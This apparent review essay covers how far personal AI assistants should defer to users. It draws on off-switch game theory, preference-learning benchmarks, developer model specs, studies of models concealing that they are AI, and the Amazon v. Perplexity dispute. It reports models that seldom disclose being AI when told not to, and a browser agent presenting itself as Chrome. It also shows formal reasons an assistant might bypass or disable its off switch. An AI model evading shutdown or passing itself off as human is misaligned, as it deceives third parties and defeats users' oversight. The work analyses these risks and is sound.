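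In a separate study, Oh and colleagues took 30 people through scenarios and tracked their trust. It fell sharply after a single step at the wrong depth, even when the outcome was correct, and a return to the right depth didn't always restore it. Participants were more forgiving about quality, and often accepted work done overnight, out of their way, even when it needed correcting. Language models used as judges missed most of this. Their trust scores largely followed how well the assistant had done the task and changed little when it overstepped. Developers who test assistants with automated judges could therefore pass an assistant that real users would stop trusting.

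### Why stated preferences are weak guides

Most respondents in these surveys were judging an assistant they had never used, and Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that the answers might change after real errors or benefits. Respondents could also say they wanted to delegate without committing to anything. Travel came top in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, but the median hypothetical payment for help with it was $3 a month, against about $9 for work tasks. People can also be wrong about which help they would welcome. Yang and colleagues suggest that someone reviewing a recording may not mark a moment as needing a reminder to get up and move, but may still find the reminder reasonable once they see it.

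The experiments used real systems but few people. Four of the ten PEARL players complained about the interruptions. Even if the ten had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all players disliking the interruptions. All ten had studied computer science, the OpenClaw users were computer science undergraduates at a single university, and more than half of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents used language models at least daily.

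Novelty could have skewed the results either way. Nine in ten ProAgent participants had never used an assistant that offers help unasked, and none of the 20 students had used OpenClaw. Some might relax after a month without problems, while others might tire by the third week of suggestions they enjoyed for 20 minutes. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

Even a perfect measure of someone's general attitude would predict little about their choice for a particular task. When Zepf and colleagues broke down the variation in their drivers' answers, differences between functions accounted for 20% and differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% was a mixture of noise and individual tastes for particular functions, such as one driver wanting the car to choose the music and another wanting it to choose the parking space. Their statistical models could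 roughly rank an unfamiliar function by how willing people would be to automate it, but barely improved on a trivial guess when predicting which level an individual would choose. The findings therefore give a developer some help with setting defaults, such as giving weather updates more freedom than text messages, but very little help with predicting what any one user wants.

People's preferences may also differ from what benefits them. The programming assistant that gave frequent help raised users' output but put them off. In the calculus study, a third of those who received unrequested help wanted more of it, but Kotalwar and colleagues found no detectable difference in test scores between the groups.

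### Learning a preference or being told it

If surveys can't predict what an individual wants, the assistant has to learn it from that person. Users can state their preferences, or the assistant can infer them from how users react.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach with MemPABench, a benchmark that simulates four users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and places changed. Each user has 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as how much it explains and how much it does alone, and each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life. The assistant works with each user for 99 sessions over four simulated months. Users never state a setting outright but only react to what the assistant does, for instance by complaining that a message went out too soon. Five times in the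 four months, something goes wrong and the user changes a preference.

The researchers tried four memory systems with each of four language models. Three of the systems store past exchanges and retrieve those that seem relevant. They chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. The fourth, which keeps notes in files, did better but applied preferences where they didn't belong. Such an assistant might learn that a user is happy for it to send work emails unchecked, and then send a personal email to the user's sister unchecked too. Even when the correct preference was available to the model, it often had trouble departing from its default behaviour.

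Simulated users only approximate real ones, and the benchmark deliberately prevents them from simply saying what they want. But the last result means that telling the assistant wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model can have the right information and still fall back on its default.

Telling an assistant one's preferences also has practical limits. With two settings for each of 14 preferences, users would face 28 choices, and few people would work through them all before knowing how the assistant behaves. Pochampally and colleagues expect that users faced with too many permissions would settle for ones that are too loose or too strict. Standing rules would shorten the list, but they help only if they match what people want.

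ProAgent combines the two approaches. A user who passes a bus stop can say that they don't care about the timetable there, and the system records this as a preference for that place. Because users state preferences as situations arise, they don't have to foresee them, and the assistant doesn't have to infer why someone dismissed a notification. In Yang and colleagues' tests, preferences learned this way reduced unwanted help by 5.8%.

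An assistant can reasonably learn from users' reactions how often to offer suggestions, because each mistake irritates the user only briefly. Reactions are a poor way to learn whether someone wants to check their emails before they go, because the assistant finds out only after sending one the user didn't want. For messages, payments and anything else that the user can't take back, the assistant should start by preparing or suggesting, and go further only once the user has said that it may. Users who would have been happy for the assistant to do more will have to make a few extra taps. Starting too boldly is worse if the people in Oh and colleagues' study are typical, because their trust didn't always come back when the assistant corrected itself.

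## How far should an assistant defer to its user?

Waiting for the user's permission helps only if the user's answer is likely to be better than the assistant's own choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true in *The Off-Switch Game*, which studies whether a capable machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the same model fits any system that can hand a decision to a person, such as an assistant booking a restaurant.

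### The off-switch game

The game has two players, an assistant and its user (a robot and a human in the original). The assistant is considering one action and aims to do what is best for the user, but it doesn't know the action's value to the user, *U*, which may be positive or negative. The user knows *U* but couldn't have written down all their preferences beforehand. The assistant can act without consulting the user, which is worth *U*, stop, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

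A perfectly rational user allows the action when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so on average it can't be worse than always acting or always stopping:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

Here *E* is the average over everything the assistant thinks possible. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

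*Δ = min{ P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0] }*.

The first term is the benefit lost by stopping, and the second is the harm risked by acting. If the assistant thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible, both terms are above zero and waiting is strictly better, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

The result depends on the user's choice being connected to the action's value. A rational user's refusal is evidence that the action was a bad idea. If the switch were instead triggered by lightning that was equally likely to strike whether the action was good or bad, leaving it exposed would never help. The assistant also has to be uncertain about the action's value. If it is sure, it has nothing to learn from the user, and any chance that the user will make a mistake is a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car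 taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off.

Today's language-model assistants don't generally choose their actions by solving this game, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will accept being stopped. It is more useful to developers for working out when making an assistant wait would benefit its users.

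### A user who makes mistakes

Suppose the only restaurant with a table on Friday sells a prepaid, non-refundable set menu, and the assistant has permission to pay. Booking is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Booking without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A perfect reviewer would stop every bad booking and allow every good one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

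Now suppose the user allows every good booking but also lets through a share *b* of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 8 − 4*b* − *c*, where *c* is the burden of being interrupted. It beats acting alone only if *b* is below 1 − *c*/4. If *c* is 1, the user has to catch more than a quarter of the bad bookings. If the user approves everything, asking is worth 4 − *c*, which is less than acting alone.

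Users can also refuse bookings they would have enjoyed. If they refuse a share *g* of the good ones, asking is worth

*8(1 − g) − 4b − c*.

Acting alone is worth 4. With an asking cost of 0.5, different reviewers compare as follows:

| The user | Good bookings refused (*g*) | Bad bookings approved (*b*) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Misses half the bad bookings | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
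| Approves everything | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Catches every bad booking but refuses half the good ones | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The overcautious user does no better than the one who approves everything, because good bookings are four times as common as bad ones here. Wängberg and colleagues give the general formula, which allows any beliefs about the action and separate error rates for good and bad actions. (Their theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the term for bad actions, but the proof has the right one.)

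Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the user approves an action with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means a less reliable user. At *β* = 10, the user in the example approves 73% of the good bookings and 12% of the bad ones, and asking is worth about 5.4 before its cost. At *β* = 20, the user approves 62% and 27%, and asking is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting alone. The assumption is plausible for someone who reads each request, but less so for someone tapping through a series of similar prompts. Experiments are needed to find out how people behave in that case.

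An assistant usually doesn't know how carefully its user is reading. Suppose the user either reviews perfectly or approves everything. With an asking cost of 0.5, asking is better if the chance of a perfect reviewer is above one in eight, because failing to ask a perfect reviewer forgoes 3.5, while asking a careless user wastes only 0.5. So suspecting that a user isn't paying attention is a weak reason to stop asking about a purchase like this.

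A developer could try to make an assistant defer more by making it less sure of what the user wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the assistant less valuable to the user, and that the loss is steeper when the assistant has more actions to choose from. An assistant told to book "somewhere nice" may have hundreds of options. They also acknowledge that the user's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the assistant could learn the user's preferences in some other way, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

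### When an assistant could do better than obey

The user in the off-switch game can only say yes or no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a user who gives a series of orders. The assistant can follow each order or do something else. The user's preferences are weights on features of the options, such as a restaurant's price and distance. The user knows the weights but sometimes gives an order that doesn't fit them. The assistant has to estimate the weights from the orders.

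An assistant that always obeys can't do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant that makes the best use of its evidence of what the user wants does at least as well on average, and that it will always obey only if the user never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the user. The eventual gain is larger with users who make more mistakes, since there is more to correct, but it takes longer to appear because their orders are weaker evidence.

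The proof assumes that the assistant's model includes everything the user cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the model. The assistant then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, a user might keep choosing expensive restaurants across town because a friend uses a wheelchair and those restaurants have no steps. An assistant that considers only price, distance and cuisine would infer that the user is bad at choosing restaurants, and might override the next request by booking a cheap, nearby restaurant that can only be reached by stairs. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The assistant became more obedient, but still did better than one that simply followed orders.

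Milli and colleagues also propose a way for an assistant to detect that its model is missing something. The assistant obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether it can explain each one separately. If it estimates preferences by finding the weights that make an order most likely, it should nearly always find preferences that justify a single order. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. They advise aiming eventually for systems that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

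A language model contains far more information about what people care about than a list of ten features does, and a current assistant would probably consider wheelchair access if it had information about the friend. But it may well lack that information, and general knowledge about people doesn't solve the problem of missing facts about one person.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

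Users lack information too. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) modeled an assistant and a user who each have private information. They found that even a well-meaning assistant can have a reason not to defer to a perfectly rational user.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

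| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and approves. The overall average is 1. The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs the old code immediately and waits only when it has the new code. Running the old code yields +3 or −1, an average of 1. With the new code, the user approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75. The gain comes from users with version 1.0, who would otherwise refuse working code because they couldn't tell it from code that would crash their computer.

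The assistant could fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user would then approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. The same holds if the user already knows everything the assistant knows. If instead the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to wait.

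Partial remedies are less reliable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues let the user learn the exact version instead of only its first digit. The best achievable average rose from 1 to 4/3, but only if the assistant ran one type of code without asking, where previously it had always waited. They also construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. How often such cases arise in practice is an open question, and the model assumes that asking has no downside and that there is only one decision.

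The file example supports making a personal assistant's prompts more informative. A prompt that mentions the prepaid menu and the host's answer about nuts gives the user a reason to say yes or no, but it takes longer to read. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs may leave something out. A user may object to an assistant running code on their computer without permission, even if the code works.

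### Asking and overseeing as a joint choice

Users with several tasks running have to decide when to check on the assistant, and the assistant has to decide when to ask them. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model both choices together. At each step, the assistant either acts alone ("plays") or asks, while the user simultaneously either trusts it or oversees it.

| | The user trusts | The user oversees |
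|---|---|---|
| The assistant plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The assistant asks | The action goes ahead | The user checks, and may replace the action or shut the assistant down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the user can't override an assistant that acts without asking. They deliberately left out an override to represent situations where forcing a stop is impractical or impossible, such as when a user notices a running task too late. Safety then depends on the assistant choosing to ask.

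Their main theorem shows that, under two assumptions, an assistant that gains by asking less can't make its user worse off. The first is that the game is a "potential game", in which each player's value is a shared function, *Φ*, plus a remainder that the player's own choices can't change. So if the assistant gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, *Φ* must have risen. The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that the user's remainder doesn't fall when the assistant asks less. Since *Φ* rises and the user's remainder doesn't fall, the user's value can't fall.

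Both assumptions are demanding. The simplest way to meet the first is to give the assistant and the user identical rewards, but this makes the theorem trivial, since whatever is good for one is then good for the other by definition. The second rules out users whose remainder includes some value from being asked, for instance because they want a say in their own arrangements whatever the outcome. Overman and Bayati reasonably present the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, but meeting it requires most of what we would want the theorem to guarantee.

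They also show that if each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most *κ* per step, any switch to playing that benefits the assistant can lower the user's total reward by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. At *γ* = 0.99 this limit is 400*κ*, accumulated over a long series of steps. A small commission on every booking could therefore add up to a substantial conflict of interest.

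Overman and Bayati tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks it to place their first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to trade or how much. The researchers trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to play the assistant and the other to play the human overseer. On test scenarios, the trained assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. So two models can learn to coordinate in this way. But the researchers had built the risky steps into the scenarios, and asking combined with overseeing always led to a safe next step. The overseer therefore only had to learn when to check, and the experiment didn't test whether it could check a step and still miss the problem.

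### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed another kind of deference in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It can act without an order or a prompt, and it has no separate goal that could give it a reason to resist being switched off.

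Asking a question is also an action that the user can rate. A user who thought about the prepaid menu would probably rate "check with me first" above "pay now", but would give a rather low rating to being asked which of two identical tables to take. An approval-directed assistant would therefore ask about the menu and not the tables, without a separate rule for either. It would also avoid hiding a fee, since few users would approve of that on reflection.

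Christiano recognised that such an agent is limited by its overseer's judgement. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers good, which may not be the moves that win. The agent can also wrongly predict what its overseer would approve. An assistant that doesn't know the user's friend uses a wheelchair will predict approval for a restaurant with stairs, whereas asking the user would give them a chance to mention the wheelchair.

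### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, last revised on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but must still be faithful to human intent and oversight.

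According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, the companies that build applications on its models direct those applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI also added a principle that the model should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop it, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI therefore expects the model to use judgement in working out what the user wants, but not in deciding whether to accept being stopped.

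How much this changes is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. For a personal assistant, a difficult case would be a clear instruction that conflicts with strong evidence of what the user wants.

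Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. The 37-page draft is intended to guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft bans certain actions outright and that the company is asking for feedback on it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Its models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if completing it would require working around the rules.

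The two companies agree that a model should let people stop it, but they differ in emphasis. OpenAI focuses more on how a model should fill gaps in its instructions, and Microsoft on what a model must not do to finish a task. If a restaurant's website blocks automated bookings, Microsoft's rule clearly requires the assistant to report that the booking failed. The rule is less helpful for an instruction like "somewhere nice", where no rule prevents the booking and the assistant has to choose a restaurant.

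"Human control" can also mean control by someone other than the user. A model that accepts correction from its developer may still refuse its user, and sometimes it should, for instance if the user asks it to book tables at five restaurants under false names, intending to cancel four. The off-switch game includes only one person, so it can't be used to resolve such a conflict.

Written rules are also evidence only of what a developer intends. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Anthropic does train its model Claude on a document explaining its intentions and reasons, but acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

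### Obedience or judgement

The case for obedience is that it doesn't depend on the assistant understanding its user. If the user orders the wrong thing and gets it, they can see what went wrong and word the next order differently. If the assistant replaces the order with its own idea, the user has to discover the change and then work out why it happened. The assistant will also struggle to notice its own errors, because if its model of the user is missing a preference, an order based on that preference looks just like a mistake by the user.

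The main difficulty with this view is that an instruction like "book dinner for Friday" leaves most of the choices open, and a user who was asked about every one would soon approve whatever the assistant proposed. Even explicit words need interpretation. A user who types "cancel Friday" after a friend falls ill probably means the dinner, and wouldn't want the assistant to cancel their dental appointment too.

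Those who favour letting assistants use their own judgement can add that an attentive assistant could catch people's slips, and that the people who make the most slips could gain the most. But Milli and colleagues' proof requires a complete model of the user's preferences, which no assistant has. Users also can't tell whether a departure from their instructions is helpful or harmful without checking, which takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

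An assistant can give users much of the benefit of its judgement without disobeying them, by telling them what it has noticed. If someone who always avoids noisy restaurants asks for a table at one with a live band, the assistant can mention the band and ask whether to go ahead. If the request was a slip, the user can correct it. If it was for the birthday of a friend who loves the band, the assistant learns something it couldn't have inferred. This takes one question, and it gives the user the information that makes deferring to them worthwhile in Garber and colleagues' model. An assistant should therefore use its judgement freely to fill gaps and raise objections, but should rarely use it to override an explicit choice about the user's own affairs.

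An assistant should defer even more readily to an order to stop. If it refuses because the user seems mistaken, it is relying on the judgement that the user is trying to check, whereas stopping unnecessarily usually causes nothing worse than a delay or a lost table. Stopping halfway can occasionally do more damage, for example when an assistant moving a reservation has cancelled the old table but not yet booked the new one. It should still stop, but it should immediately tell the user that they have no table and offer to finish the job.

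## Should an assistant say that it is an AI and whom it acts for?

An assistant can follow its user's wishes exactly and still mislead the restaurant host who answers its call. The host may want to know that the caller is an AI, whom it is booking for, and which company made it. An assistant can reveal any of these without the others. "Google's AI assistant is calling to book a table" leaves out the customer. If the assistant says "I'm calling for Anna Reid", the host learns the customer's name but will probably assume the caller is human.

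Website operators tend to know whom an assistant acts for, but not that it is an AI. When an assistant shops through its user's Amazon account, Amazon knows from the login who the customer is. But it may not be able to tell whether the customer or software is clicking, or which company made the software.

### From Duplex to the shibboleth rule

Google first demonstrated its calling system, Duplex, in May 2018. According to Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), Duplex said "um" and "uh", which Google described as "sounding natural" and others as "human impersonation". It also says that people routinely took Duplex for a human in tests reported by The Verge, a technology news site.

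The Stanford group proposed a "shibboleth rule", under which an autonomous AI must identify itself as an AI whenever a person or another machine asks. The AI would do this with a cryptographic token, a hard-to-forge piece of data that others can check. The token would also identify the product and, for systems that change as they learn, carry a fingerprint of their ownership and training history. It might not name the user, because the company that runs an assistant may also own it.

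A token suits exchanges between machines better than phone calls, because a host on the phone has no way to check one. The Stanford group also left open whether an AI crisis counsellor could justifiably hide that it is an AI if it can only help callers who think it is human, and whether some AIs should identify themselves before anyone asks. They also expected that some people might pretend to be bots to escape blame.

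### Do people treat a known AI worse?

One reason for an assistant not to say that it is an AI is that people may cooperate less with a machine. Talal Rahwan, a computer scientist at New York University Abu Dhabi, and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes the game, in which two players repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Steady cooperation earns the most points in the long run, but a player can gain in the short term by betraying a partner who cooperates.

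In one experiment, a bot that posed as a person was better than real people at getting its partners to cooperate. When players knew it was a bot, it did worse than a human partner, even though its strategy would have left both sides better off. At least 150 people in each condition played 50 rounds with the bot, and those who knew what it was didn't get over their distrust as the game went on. Telling them that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

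This is evidence that honesty can disadvantage the user, but a restaurant booking is not much like the game. The host has little to gain by betraying the caller and usually wants to fill the table. The result seems more relevant to an assistant that is haggling over a refund. The bot in the game also wasn't acting for anyone, whereas a host who is rude to an assistant may lose a customer. And people have had several more years of talking to AI systems since then, so the penalty may have grown or shrunk.

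Rahwan and colleagues suggested asking the public for general consent to occasional deception, since asking before each conversation would give the bot away. This would be hard to justify for personal assistants. A restaurant can't sensibly consent in advance to deception by every customer's software, and the deceived player might not have agreed to it even though both players would have scored more points. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University who was not involved in the study, thinks people should at least be able to find out afterwards.

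### Disclosure by design

Most of these worries assume that an assistant can reliably identify itself when it should. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose training the model itself to do this. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Under their proposal, a model must plainly say that it is an AI when someone directly asks whether it is an AI or a human. It can still play a role, for example by answering yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", but it may not answer yes to "Are you a human?"

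They prefer this to relying on labels in an app, because whoever builds a product on the model can leave the label out, and a phone call has no screen to show one. Watermarks and similar technical marks can help identify AI-generated speech later, but checking them during a live call is still difficult. A model trained to answer honestly would do so in any product, provided the training remains effective there.

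So far, AI models have not reliably disclosed that they are AIs. Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text conversations, and most disclosed it nearly every time when instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Giving the models a name and an age cut the rate to under 50% for most of them. When the instructions also told them never to say that they were AIs, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Even with an added line that required disclosure, the rate stayed below 25%.

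Even a model that always disclosed that it was an AI when asked would help only people who think to ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing kidnapping scams that use a family member's cloned voice to demand a ransom. They chose disclosure only when asked partly because unprompted reminders would spoil role-play for people who enjoy it. That is a good reason for companion apps, but it doesn't apply to a restaurant booking, where the host never agreed to role-play. An assistant that phones a stranger should identify itself at the start.

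### What people ask and how models answer

The questions in that study came from the researchers. Gausen, Wallbridge and others at the institute then ran a much larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), with questions from the public. They first surveyed 503 people in the UK, 63% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in commercial settings such as customer service. They also read 50 Reddit discussions to find rarer cases, including dating and financial scams.

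Next, they showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of an imagined conversation and asked them what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

| What people did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 31% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the other side's life or role | 18% | "Are you married?" |
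| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do | 11% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a trick that works on AI systems | 3% | Telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe |
| Didn't clearly probe | 37% | Ending the conversation, or checking in some other way |

The researchers then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about disclosure. Only a clear statement that the model was an AI counted as disclosure, so the figures combine evasive answers with outright claims to be human.

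Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% for the text models and from 10% to 57% for the speech models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time and its older GPT-4o 13%, while all the Google models were among the lowest. The exact wording of the question explained more of the variation (26% in text and 37% in speech) than the choice of model did (18% and 10%). Models also disclosed less in scam and dating scenarios, where people have more to lose, than in customer service.

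The researchers varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. With no role to play, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75–91% of conversations, and with a role in 52–78%. Adding "Never say you are AI" cut this to 3–27%. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to below 5%, from nearly 90% with no role. Conversation length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more or less often than at the start, depending on the topic.

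### From customer service to personal assistants

Unlike a customer service AI, a personal assistant talks to the company on the customer's behalf, but the host who takes the call is in much the same position as the people in RealityTest. A busy host probably won't ask "Are you an AI?" and is more likely to ask for a name. If the assistant gives its user's name as its own, it has passed itself off as the user without denying that it is an AI. RealityTest's headline figures cover only direct questions about whether the model is an AI, so a model could score 100% and still do this on every call.

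The suppression result in *RealityTest* came from an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business gives to a model. A restaurant is more likely to deal with an assistant whose user has typed "don't tell them you're an AI" for fear of getting a worse table. That instruction might have less effect, especially if the system prompt requires disclosure, because developers generally train models to put the system prompt above the user's messages. But a developer could apparently make its assistant pass as human by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

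Google's results also show why the model and the product need separate tests. Its models were among the least likely to disclose, yet its calling product announces itself to every restaurant. A fixed announcement doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on how the host words a question. But a manager who takes over the phone halfway through won't have heard it, so an assistant needs both an announcement and a model that answers honestly.

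### Whose booking is it?

An assistant that phones a restaurant to book a table can say that it is an AI without saying whom the table is for. The law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries, when one person (the agent) does business for another (the principal). Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain how the principal's identity affects who is responsible for a deal.

If the agent discloses the principal and has authority to make the deal, the contract is between the principal and the third party, and the agent is not a party to it. If the agent hides that there is a principal, the third party can hold the agent to the contract, since the agent was the only other party they knew about. An agent who admits to acting for someone but won't say whom can also be liable. An assistant that says "Google's AI assistant is calling for a customer", without naming the customer,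 is closest to this last case.

These rules give human agents an incentive to say whom they act for, because they could be personally liable if they don't. This incentive doesn't work on an AI assistant, which has no money and can't be sued. If the assistant books a restaurant table without giving the user's name and nobody turns up, the restaurant can only pursue the developer, if it can work out who that is. Developers or legislators therefore have to supply another incentive to disclose.

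Riedl and Desai think online payment already solves much of the problem, since a shop learns who is paying, or at least which bank will cover the purchase. It doesn't help with promises made before a payment or without one, such as a table booked by phone with no deposit. They point to bots that book tables and resell the reservations, leaving the restaurant with an empty table if no buyer appears. A restaurant may want to turn those bots away while accepting a real customer's assistant, and it can only do so if assistants reveal whom they represent. Developers usually train models to be honest, but Riedl and Desai argue that this training doesn't yet include disclosing whom the model acts for.

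On websites, access tokens could automatically show that an assistant is an AI and whom it acts for. At present, an assistant that uses its user's logged-in browser looks just like the user to the site. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, favour tokens that link the assistant to the user who authorised it. Developers could build these on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people sign in to one service through another or give an app limited access to an account. A site could then accept a paying customer's assistant and reject an unknown bot. Where a person could browse anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let the assistant show that someone has authorised it without saying who.

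### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an assistant that didn't identify itself is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Browsers send each site a short line of text that identifies the browser. According to the complaint quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Comet's assistant identified itself as Google Chrome, although Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an assistant inherits its user's permissions.

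Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. Temporary stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

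The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court also read the law as covering access by a person, and held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. It therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The judges were also concerned that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

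This is the court mentioned earlier that treats an assistant as a tool. Its ruling decides only who "accessed" Amazon under these two laws, on the evidence so far, and not whether the assistant should have said what it was. The result might differ for an assistant with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the site directly, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out, and few users would know which kind they have.

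The ruling could also leave users worse off, because the court said in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service with them. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the people who use Perplexity's assistant. Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms, so if the assistant hides what it is, the customer may be in breach because of a choice the developer made without the customer's knowledge.

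Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

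Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can use stored passwords without seeing them, but the company didn't respond to journalists' questions about the block.

### What the law requires

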